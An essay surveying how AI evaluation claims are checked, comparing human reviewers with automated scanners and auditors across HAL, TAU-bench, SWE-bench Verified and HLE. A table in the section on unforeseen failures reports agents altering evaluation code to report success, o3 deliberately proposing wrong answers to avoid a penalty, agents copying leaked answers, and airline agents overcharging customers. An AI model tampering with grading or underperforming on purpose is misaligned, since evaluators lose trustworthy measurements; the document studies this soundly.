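# Human review and automated checking of claims in AI evaluation

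## What it means to certify an evaluation claim

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. An evaluation claim is any statement in the resulting report that its writers want others to rely on, such as "the model solved 62% of the tasks", "agent A costs half as much as agent B", or "no dangerous capability was found". The people who rely on these claims include companies deciding whether to release a model, regulators deciding whether to step in, and customers deciding which agent to buy, and most of them did not run the test.

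People disagree about who or what should decide whether a claim can be relied on. Some hold that a person must sign off, others put more trust in automated checks, and a third group would divide the work. Much of the dispute depends on how people behave when they check things, and most of the evidence on that comes from code review, fact-checking and auditing. The easiest way to see what there is to check in an AI evaluation is to follow one claim from its origin to the written report.

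### From task to sentence

A group at Princeton University maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. An agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, its prompts and a loop to act in. HAL ran nine models on TAU-bench Airline, a test in which the agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer, using both a scaffold specific to that benchmark (Tool-Calling) and HAL's all-purpose one (the Generalist). On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution touches the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower, which could suggest that general-purpose scaffolds are less accurate. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed the results from HAL's published files, without running any agent, and found no gap.

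HAL's page for the full set, *τ-bench (airline, original)* (the same benchmark under its Greek name), has a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Some tasks are impossible on purpose. In these, the customer wants to change a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

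The next step is the model run, where a scaffold can expose test answers to the model. HAL used to list a third scaffold, Few-Shot, whose demonstration file contained examples from the test set. The HAL team removed Few-Shot's results in December 2025, according to the changelog on the leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

Each run leaves a transcript (or log), the full record of messages, tool calls and outputs. HAL's TAU-bench records contained the grader's actions as well as the agent's. To work out the correct end state, TAU-bench's grader replays the reference actions through the same environment that the agent used. The environment appends every action to one list, which HAL stored as the agent's own. Liu found grader actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence.

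The 13 points came from the scorer, the code that turns a finished run into a pass or a fail. TAU-bench computes a score only when an episode formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a terminating tool (such as one that hands the customer to a human colleague) or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist instead sends one closing message and exits its own loop. Unless it has already handed the customer over, this usually doesn't trigger the grader, and the archive records a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu applied the benchmark's own scoring rule to the ungraded episodes, the Generalist's pooled accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, Tool-Calling's barely changed, and the two tied.

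The rankings of individual models moved less than that suggests. The Generalist had trailed for eight of the nine models and now trails for seven, but with 40 to 82 records per model, gaps of a few points are too small to show which agent is better. Among 27 archived runs, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings reversed. Most of the pooled gain also comes from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes those by leaving the database unchanged, which is much the same leniency that let the empty-response agent pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but that rise is well supported because the agent's own calls include the required change in each of the 23 newly passing episodes.

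Aggregation, which reduces many runs to one figure, failed in HAL's cost column. The code summed usage over every logged call, including wrapper calls that carry the same response as the call inside them. The total was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so the error distorted comparisons between rows. One row listed $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99, and both amounts are plausible for fifty airline tasks. Aggregation choices can also change the result when nobody makes a mistake. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) re-graded stored outputs under different reporting rules. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the same outputs had a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. They also audited 50 popular training and evaluation repositories and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside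 the headline score.

A score can also change after publication, when someone runs old transcripts through new grading code. Liu did this for τ²-bench, a later benchmark in the same family. An announced correction to its banking tasks moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks, which the changelog listed without a warning about comparability, flipped 77 of 800 results and reversed the order of two models. On the telecom tasks, the re-grading command treated four files as the wrong type and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. It printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score for each file, 59 to 82 points lower than before.

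The last part to certify is the sentence in the report, "generality costs accuracy," which goes beyond what even a correct score could support. The two scaffolds have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. The scores therefore compare two pieces of software as built and don't isolate the effect of generality.

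None of these errors produced a figure outside the range a reader would expect. Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks the maintainers had reproduced all three on their own archive and added notes to the leaderboard, but they did not change the archived numbers. Their confirmation makes the HAL findings about as secure as such findings get. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied when Liu wrote. Liu also expects other leaderboards to have similar faults, based on how people build these pipelines and not on a survey of them.

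### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to check is that a number comes from the stated run. Anyone with the stored records and the rule for adding them up can recompute the number and see whether it matches. But outsiders often don't have the records. Masters and colleagues cite two scores for LLaMA-65B on the same question-answering benchmark, 63.7 under one group's evaluation code and 48.8 under another's. Neither group's pipeline publishes the prompts and outputs that an outsider would need to explain the difference.

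To confirm that the scorer graded correctly, somebody has to look at the model's output and know what a right answer is. Zhu and colleagues say an evaluation has outcome validity when a passing result indicates that the agent did the task. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, an agent could score 100% without resolving any task.

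Re-grading a test cannot establish that it measures what its makers say it measures. This property is called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon in question. For that paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

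Checking such a claim takes new data. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using about 1,050 GPU-hours, to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike. BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in the announcement of a new commercial model. That score ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and counts "not answerable" as correct. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The result is good reason to distrust BBQ's label as a bias test. It is weaker evidence about what BBQ measures instead, because a model's general ability may drive its scores on many tests, and the analysis does not remove that effect.

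A conclusion about safety depends on all of this and on further inferences. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how people infer from a score that it reflects a capability, that the capability carries over to real use, and that the system is safe to deploy. Each inference can fail separately. An agent can reach the right final answer through a forbidden action, which only the transcript would reveal. Even when a test finds no dangerous capability, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that such capabilities could go undetected because models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. Missing grades can also mislead. In HAL's archive, an episode that nobody graded showed a zero, exactly as if the agent could not do the task. In a test for dangerous capabilities,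 that zero would be taken as evidence of safety.

People who check safety conclusions end up weighing arguments. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) collected 19 studies bearing on whether developers could lose the ability to predict or steer their systems. Three team members independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions and settled differences by majority vote. No study achieved high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting its result to hold outside the experiment. The team adds that responsible researchers may never be able to run an experiment with high external validity on the most dangerous behaviours.

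### Checking, verifying and certifying

Checking a claim means looking for evidence that it is false. Verifying it means completing a check and reaching a verdict on a stated question, such as whether a second run gives the same score. Certifying it means recording a decision, made by a named person or a specified procedure, that others may rely on the claim.

Verifiers can easily check something narrower than what readers will rely on. In March 2026 every row of *TAU-bench Airline*, including the $149.98 row, had a tick under "Verified". According to the page, a tick meant that the HAL team had reproduced the result. The tick on the $149.98 row may well have been accurate, but rerunning faulty code reproduces its faults, as Liu points out.

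*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes something close to full certification. Each consequential claim would get a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for it, and a designated assessor would examine whether that evidence supports the claimed use. The assessor would have to justify how much evidence to require, given how serious an error would be and whether it could be reversed, rather than apply a universal accuracy threshold.

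Four sorts of checker can do the work:

- A deterministic check is a fixed program that gives the same verdict every time. For the cost column, Liu proposes dividing the usage over all logged calls by the usage over the outermost calls only. A ratio of exactly two means double counting.
- A heuristic check is a rule of thumb that usually indicates a problem or its absence. Liu's first audit counted an episode as graded only if the reference actions stood at the end of its record. That was a sensible rule, and it missed 73 Generalist episodes in which they sat in the middle; Liu later posted a correction. A program can apply such a rule identically every time. It is still a heuristic, because the pattern and the fact can come apart.
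- A model judge is a language model that grades an output or decides whether the evidence supports a claim. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, one compares an agent's free-text answers with the reference. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues asks for evidence of a judge's accuracy, its consistency with itself and its agreement with people.
- A human reviewer is a person who reads the claim against the evidence and gives a verdict, like the experts who coded benchmarks for Bean and colleagues. Two of them independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so human verdicts vary too.

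Human reviewers usually work with tools, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, she accepts the Generalist's 0.30 because the pipeline reported no fault. In an error of commission, she follows wrong advice. For example, a model judge marks a permitted refund as a policy violation, and she records a violation although the transcript in front of her shows that the policy allowed the refund.

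### How many errors a checker catches

Whoever or whatever does the checking, a simple identity governs the result:

share of errors caught = coverage × detection rate

Coverage is the share of all claims that the checker examines. The detection rate is the share of the false claims examined that the checker catches. Multiplying the two gives the exact share of all false claims caught if false claims are as likely as true ones to be examined. A reviewer who is good at spotting which claims to examine will catch a larger share than this, and one who picks the easy claims will catch a smaller share.

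Suppose an organisation has 1,000 evaluation claims, of which 100 are false. A reviewer has time to read 30% of the claims, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the false ones she reads. A program checks every claim, catches 60% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Reviewer | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims examined | 300 | 1,000 |
| False claims among them | 30 | 100 |
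| False claims caught | 24 | 60 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 0 (assumed) | 45 |

The program finds two and a half times as many errors as the reviewer, although she is more likely to spot an error in a claim she reads. Reading more carefully would not close the gap, since even a perfect reader would find only 30 errors in 300 claims. To match the program at her present detection rate, she would have to read 75% of the claims (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60). The program's drawback is its false alarms. Of its 105 flags, 60 are right, a precision of 57% for the verdict "flagged as wrong", so somebody has to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

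The reliability of the reviewer's certification depends on whether it covers the 700 claims she never opened. If she certifies only the claims she read and passed, she certifies 276, less than 28% of the total, and 6 of them are false, so 98% of her certifications are right. If she certifies the whole report except the claims she flagged, she certifies 976, of which 76 are false, so 92% are right. The program certifies every claim it does not flag, which comes to 895 claims with 40 false, or about 96% right. On these numbers, her certification is more reliable than the program's only if it is limited to the claims she read.

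Full coverage does not help when the detection rate is zero. HAL's tick appeared on every row of the airline table, but the reproduction behind it revealed neither the doubled costs nor the ungraded episodes. The detection rate also depends on both the checker and the kind of claim. A program that recomputes totals might catch nearly every arithmetic error in a report but have no way to detect that the report's bias test actually measures reasoning.

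## The case for requiring a person to certify

People who want a person to sign off on evaluation claims argue first that some failures take everyone by surprise, so nobody has written a check for them. They add that some claims depend on what a test means, which is a matter of judgement, and that someone has to answer for a claim when others act on it. They conclude that an automated procedure should never certify a claim alone, however often it is right.

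Surprise and judgement are reasons for a person to examine the evidence, while accountability is a reason for her to sign the result, which she can do without examining the evidence. The case for human certification needs both kinds of reason, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Kirgis and colleagues began by closely reading hundreds of agent transcripts from well-known benchmarks and leaderboards, and sorted the oddities into groups. They then compared the groups with reports from organisations that test advanced models, to see whether others had documented the same problems. These included the research groups METR and Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US agency CAISI. A selection from their list:

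| What happens in the run | Effect on the score | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finds the answers | Too high | Cybersecurity agents found the exact answer strings in online write-ups |
| The agent tampers with the grading | Too high | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |
| The agent fails on purpose | Too low | The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 proposed wrong answers to physics questions, to avoid a penalty for doing too well |
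| The agent refuses the task | Too low | A cybersecurity test counted refusals as inability |
| The test environment lacks a tool | Too low | Installing missing Python packages raised a cybersecurity result by 10% |
| The agent does damage along the way | Hides the harm | Airline agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount |

Readers cannot learn any of this from a pass rate. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better tests could solve the problem in theory, but they doubt that even rigorous designers can foresee every shortcut as tasks get longer and agents become more capable.

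Two of their cases concern scoring code that marked good work as bad. On HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, a bug understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues take the figure from a METR post and do not record who or what found the bug. The bug was probably not an isolated error. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily game the task, or the scoring function had errors.

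The other case comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Kirgis and colleagues put the understatement at 17% and blame over-strict confidence intervals. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives a fuller account. The benchmark's makers had run each task by hand three times and used the spread of the results to set a range of acceptable answers. For some tasks, all three runs gave the same number, so the range had no width and the scorer rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks had vague instructions, and the scorer failed agents that had interpreted them reasonably.

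Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the HAL team, identified several of these problems in a run of Claude Opus 4.5. The team then read the agent's answers, manually marked eight as correct, and dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%.

This is a very strong example for human review, because a person noticed the errors and other people confirmed them. The benchmark's makers had not been careless. When they built it, the best agents scored around 20%, so few answers were good enough to expose the faults. A one-line program could have flagged every acceptable range with zero width, but nobody wrote it because nobody had thought of the problem.

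In their own study of TAU-bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues combined human review with automated tools. They looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, and used these to write a rubric. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric to failed runs. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. The judges had flagged 23 and 24 of those 25, but also 12 and 9 tasks that the researchers considered sound.

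The human reviewers here mainly removed false alarms. It is hard to say what they would have found alone, because they checked after the automated pass. Their verdicts have some independent support. A team at Amazon that also checked by hand flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were on the list by Kirgis and colleagues.

That study's headline result is that removing the faulty tasks raises the average chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is mostly because the number of tasks halves. The agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks five times running, so the average number of tasks passed barely changes, from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25. The rubric also considered only failed runs, and the CORE-Bench team likewise regraded answers that the scorer had rejected. Reviewers who look only at failures can raise a score but never lower it, because they miss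 false passes like those of the empty-response agent on TAU-bench.

The possibility of unexpected failures is a good reason for somebody to read transcripts with an open mind, but it doesn't establish that the reader must be human. Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that it does. They want people to choose the questions and validate a sample of the labels, and they expect automated searches of transcripts to do much of the reading. To justify human certification on these grounds, we would need evidence that people notice unexpected failures that models miss. CORE-Bench shows that people notice such failures, but it isn't evidence that models would miss them, because nobody reports having asked a model to look.

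### Claims that turn on judgement

The case for requiring a person to certify may be stronger when it is hard to decide what counts as right. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and developers cite their models' scores on it as evidence of deep reasoning. After outsiders complained of wrong answers in the key, Zhai, Wang and colleagues organised an expert review of the whole set, which they report in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

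The experts came from two outside suppliers and an in-house team. Most were researchers at master's or doctoral level, trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise took the contentious cases. The paper does not give their number.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' results as auxiliary evidence. A question that strong models all failed could go back to the experts, but agreement among the models did not count as proof that the key was right. In-house experts made the decision, and they required positive evidence in a question's favour, not just the absence of a known fault.

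In the second stage, two expert teams separately repaired each fixable question without changing what it was meant to test. Models also suggested repairs, and in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them. The process kept 668 questions as they were (27%), repaired 1,143 (46%) and left 689 uncertain (28%).

Correcting an answer key can require a judgement about what a question means. One question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asked what share of proposals the main model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The original key gave an answer of less than 1, because different routines on a graphics chip round numbers differently. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1 because they took the question to be about the algorithm, not the chip. Each answer is correct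 under one reading of the question, so somebody had to decide which reading was intended.

Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the verified set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or answer had changed. These gains fit the idea that the old key contained many mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the repairs are correct. Models helped propose the new answers, and answers chosen that way will tend to agree with those models give. One prompt in the appendix even describes a model as "the final adjudicator" between rival repairs. Zhai and colleagues maintain that experts made the final decisions, but they did not compare the result with the work of experts alone. They also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those scored, though the gain for Qwen3-Max-Thinking was unremarkable.

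The 689 uncertain questions support the case for human certification less well. The experts repaired questions only in five fields where other people can reproduce a verdict, and set aside questions from fields with looser conventions. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the problem statements in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. They certified most readily where someone can derive the right answer, and held back where more depended on judgement. A careful certifier should do this, but it makes the project better evidence that experts can recognise questions of judgement than that they can settle them.

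An answer key is also simpler than a claim about what a score means. Kirgis and colleagues asked whether a good TAU-bench result shows that an agent could work in customer service, where customers will press it to break the rules. They came up with this question themselves, then used a model judge to count how often agents gave in on the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer applies this pressure. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same reliability score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

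METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing. Many of the objections concerned readability and the project's own standards. It is up to the maintainers to set those standards, even if a model might learn to predict their decisions.

### Someone to answer for the claim

The accountability argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, so improving automated checkers does not address it. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the advice that AI systems give at work, such as recommendations on software design. They argue that even if AI could verify its own output perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a human endorser who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

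But a signature is evidence that a claim is true only if the signer is less likely to sign a false claim than a true one. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 claims were false. If the endorser signs all 1,000 without reading them, 90% of the signed claims are true, the same as before she signed.

Even if a person signs a report without reading it, her signature gives an injured party someone to hold responsible, and fear of blame may make her read the next one. That works only if people discover the errors and trace them to her, and if she could have found them with the time and access she had. Otherwise she takes the blame for a process she did not control. By Liu and colleagues' standard, she has not endorsed the report's claims, because she does not understand them.

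A person can also be accountable for a claim without examining it herself. The head of an evaluation team might take responsibility for choosing and testing an automated checker, much as a laboratory director is responsible for the lab's instruments. Accountability therefore requires a responsible person, but whether that person must read the evidence depends on the arguments about surprise and judgement.

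Liu and colleagues propose that the endorser record more than a name. In their example, an engineer called Alice validates a warning about database connections. The record gives the date, the evidence, her confidence and the uses she did not validate, and a colleague later adds an exception. An evaluator could similarly list which transcripts she read and which conclusions she did not check. Readers could then tell if she had signed without reading the transcripts.

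Liu and colleagues also address the worry that human approval would slow everything down. They propose expert review for high-stakes claims and an "unvalidated" label for the rest, and they say one engineer's validation could serve 99 later developers. This would save work if the engineer was careful, but if she made a mistake, all 99 would rely on it. They report no trial of the scheme and leave testing whether validated records reduce errors to future work.

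### When people approve faulty tests

The strongest evidence against human certification comes from a benchmark that people had already screened. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported bug from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on its fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems to remove those with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. The resulting 500-problem benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became one that developers cited whenever they released a model.

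OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that a good fix did not need. In 26, they tested for things that were not in the description, and the other 7 had assorted faults.

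The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the reviewers picked problems that a strong model struggled with. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 of the 500 approved problems were faulty. The precision of the verdict "certified" was therefore at most 84%, although three experts reviewed every problem.

OpenAI does not explain why the first reviewers missed so much, but one of its examples suggests a reason. The tests for a problem in the pylint project import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the description. The import looks harmless next to the original fix. The fault becomes obvious when someone writes a correct fix that uses a different function name and the tests crash.

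Faulty tests can also produce passes that mean little. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning the software version that introduced it. The model had apparently learned the project's history in training.

Defenders of human review can point out that people found these faults too. OpenAI credits several large rounds of human labelling, and it still regards the screened set as a big improvement on the original. On this reading, the mistake was to treat approval as permanent. CORE-Bench supports this, because its faults also went unnoticed until agents became good enough to run into them. Perhaps a benchmark's certificate should lapse when a much stronger model appears.

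This reply is only half convincing. The second review needed at least 828 individual readings (138 × 6) to find faults that the first had missed in 5,097 (1,699 × 3). The extra engineers on each problem must have helped, but they also knew where to look because of o3's failures. The audit is better evidence for having people follow up an automated signal than for having them read unaided.

Defenders can also point to HLE-Verified, which let experts answer "uncertain" so that they did not have to certify a problem merely because they saw nothing wrong with it. This rule makes the certified share smaller. After all the repairs, more than a quarter of HLE still had no certificate.

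### Oversight that legitimises faulty systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raised a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are largely unable to provide the required oversight. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems without correcting them, giving agencies and vendors a false sense of security and letting them shift the blame for harm to the human overseers.

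If Green is right, a useless reviewer is worse than none, because her presence removes the pressure to fix the system. The same could happen with AI evaluations. A company can answer regulators with a signed safety conclusion even if the signer never opened a transcript.

Green's overseers include officials who handle a stream of individual cases with an algorithm's advice, while an evaluator may have weeks to examine one claim, along with the records needed to test it. Defenders can fairly say that his evidence about overseers does not settle how well evaluators do their job. The difference shrinks if the evaluator has hundreds of claims to approve before a release, since the effort spent on each claim tends to fall as workload grows.

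Defenders can also answer that Green criticizes requiring a human to be present, while they want a human to investigate, for example by assessing a "Validity Case". It would be harder to shift blame onto a reviewer who had the power to stop a release and had recorded what she examined.

Green's remedy is compatible with this. He would make agencies justify their use of an algorithm, show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. A defender of human certification can accept the same burden of proof, but would then need to know how many false claims the certifiers catch. Neither the CORE-Bench correction nor HLE-Verified includes that figure, because nobody planted known errors or had a second group recheck what the first had approved. OpenAI did recheck part of SWE-bench Verified, which led to the 84% ceiling.

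## The case for relying on automated checks

People who favour automated checks point first to the amount of text to review. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, at a cost of about $40,000. The model calls used 2.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would take someone reading 250 words a minute roughly 60 working years to read. Much of the text repeats because agents resend earlier messages with each call, but reading even a tenth of it would take six years.

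A program can check every run, and because it doesn't tire, it treats the last transcript the same as the first. Its makers can publish the rule it applies for critics to read and rerun. They can also measure its errors by testing it on cases with known answers. An organisation can test its human reviewers the same way, but the result applies only to those people under those conditions, while anyone can use the tested version of a program.

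Automated checking can be useful even if the program is worse than a careful reader at judging a single claim. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the program detected a smaller share of the errors in the claims it checked, but it caught more errors overall because it checked every claim. A program can recompute a total or an average. Most other claims need a model judge, as do the recent tools for finding faults in benchmarks.

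### Scanning transcripts against a rubric

Kapoor and colleagues scanned 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour matching a written rubric. They searched for problems such as failed tool calls, violated instructions and shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents had found the reference answer online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the failure may not reflect its ability.

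The most serious problem found was that TAU-bench's Few-Shot scaffold, which came from the benchmark's official repository, contained leaked test examples. Kapoor and colleagues had already finished and paid for the runs when log analysis exposed the leak. This is good evidence that a scan can find faults that a benchmark's users have overlooked. It also supports checking earlier, since a short program that compared the demonstrations with the test set could have found the leak before the first run.

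The HAL team checked a sample of Docent's flags by hand, which measures precision but not the detection rate. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, estimated both. Their scanner is a model that receives one transcript and a rubric for one kind of fault. It returns a score and its reasons:

- 0 means no evidence of the fault.
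- 1 means ambiguous evidence.
- 2 means a clear fault that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the test.
- 3 means a clear fault that changes whether agents pass.

A score of 2 or 3 counts as a flag. The team developed the prompts on transcripts that people had graded without the scanner and on deliberately broken tasks. They then froze the prompts and ran them on new tasks, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scanning models. To confirm the results, people graded a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and the team reweighted the sample to represent the whole set.

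| Fault | GPT-5.4 detection rate | GPT-5.4 precision | Sonnet 4.6 detection rate | Sonnet 4.6 precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| A guess could pass | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| The answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| A tool or the environment failed | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

(Precision here is for the verdict "flagged as wrong".)

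These results are uneven, and some are very uncertain. The last row depends on only ten confirmed faults, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's detection rate of 74% runs from 42% to 100%. The graders could see the scanner's output, which may have led them to accept weak flags, inflating the precision, or to overlook faults the scanner had missed, inflating the detection rate.

Anyone who looked only at scores would miss some of the confirmed faults. One CORE-Bench task required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels on the final plot. The agent read the labels from the plotting script instead. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

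The false alarms often came from missing context. In one τ²-bench conversation, the simulated customer told the agent which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 scored this 3, as a leaked answer, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly scored it 0, as something an ordinary customer would say. Both models flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to break into vulnerable websites, probably because the task involves looking for hidden information.

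To certify runs automatically, we need to know what share of unflagged transcripts are clean. GPT-5.4's figures for visible answers imply that a program certifying every unflagged transcript as free of this fault would be right about 95% of the time. Certifying every transcript without checking any would be right about 87% of the time, because about 13% of all transcripts had the fault.

### Auditing the task before any run

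Other faults are visible before an agent starts. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built a tool called BenchGuard that gives a model the task's instructions, its reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment. The model goes through them in a fixed order:

1. It works out what the instructions ask for.
2. It checks whether the reference solution computes that.
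3. It checks whether the grading script tests for that.
4. It looks for missing information that a solver could not discover.
5. It checks whether the task can run in its environment.
6. It merges duplicate findings and reports the rest, each with a severity, a confidence score and the lines of evidence.

Many of the faults appear only when someone compares two of these files. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, an agent that followed the instructions would fail the following two tasks. One task's instructions named a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution opened a different file sampled at 100 hertz. Another task asked for a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation, but its grading script checked for the drugs' ordinary names.

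The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults that BenchGuard's audit had found, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds. Their confirmation is strong evidence that the faults are real, but it does not show how many others BenchGuard missed, because all 12 came from its own audit.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test of the detection rate. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues broke the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. Another model matched the findings to the issues, and the team then checked every exact match by hand. The comparison is not fully independent, because four of the paper's six authors are affiliated with Phylo, the company the revised set came from. Tu and colleagues say the experts worked independently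 of BenchGuard.

The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including many duplicates, for less than $15. Reviewing the findings that didn't match the experts' list took under an hour and left five groups of possible faults. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, a step the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged it.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) applied the same idea on a far larger scale. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), is an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that opens the task files and looks for problems with the instructions, environment or grading. ABA judges whether most of five hypothetical competent developers, given the instructions, would produce a solution that the tests accept. A fault is minor if expertise and some searching would lead them to such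 a solution, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough.

ABA audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged 25.7% as having a major fault. Auditing cost about 60 cents per task on average in six sampled benchmarks. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings (54 according to the paper's appendix), they judged 73% to be right and 91% to be at least partly right. The true share of tasks with major faults could be higher or lower than 25.7%, because the review doesn't show whether false alarms outnumber missed faults.

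Flags were most common in safety and alignment benchmarks, where ABA gave 42.2% of tasks a major flag, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. That rate would worry anyone who relies on safety conclusions, but it needs separate confirmation. The 12 hand-checked benchmarks included none from the safety group, where answers are often harder to define.

### Adding the runs to the audit

ABA can also review agents' attempts at the task. In this mode, it receives the transcript, the agent's final output and the test results along with the task files, and decides whether a failure was due to the agent or the benchmark. The verdict uses the same severity scale.

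For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, required the agent to set up a virtual machine that would accept keyboard input from a program. The test looked for the connection at one file path, which the instructions didn't give, so an agent could build a working machine and still fail.

Wang and colleagues checked this mode by reviewing 25 of the major issues it found in SWE-bench Verified. They judged 23 to be right and one partly right. Counting only the 23, its precision was 92%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 75% and 98%.

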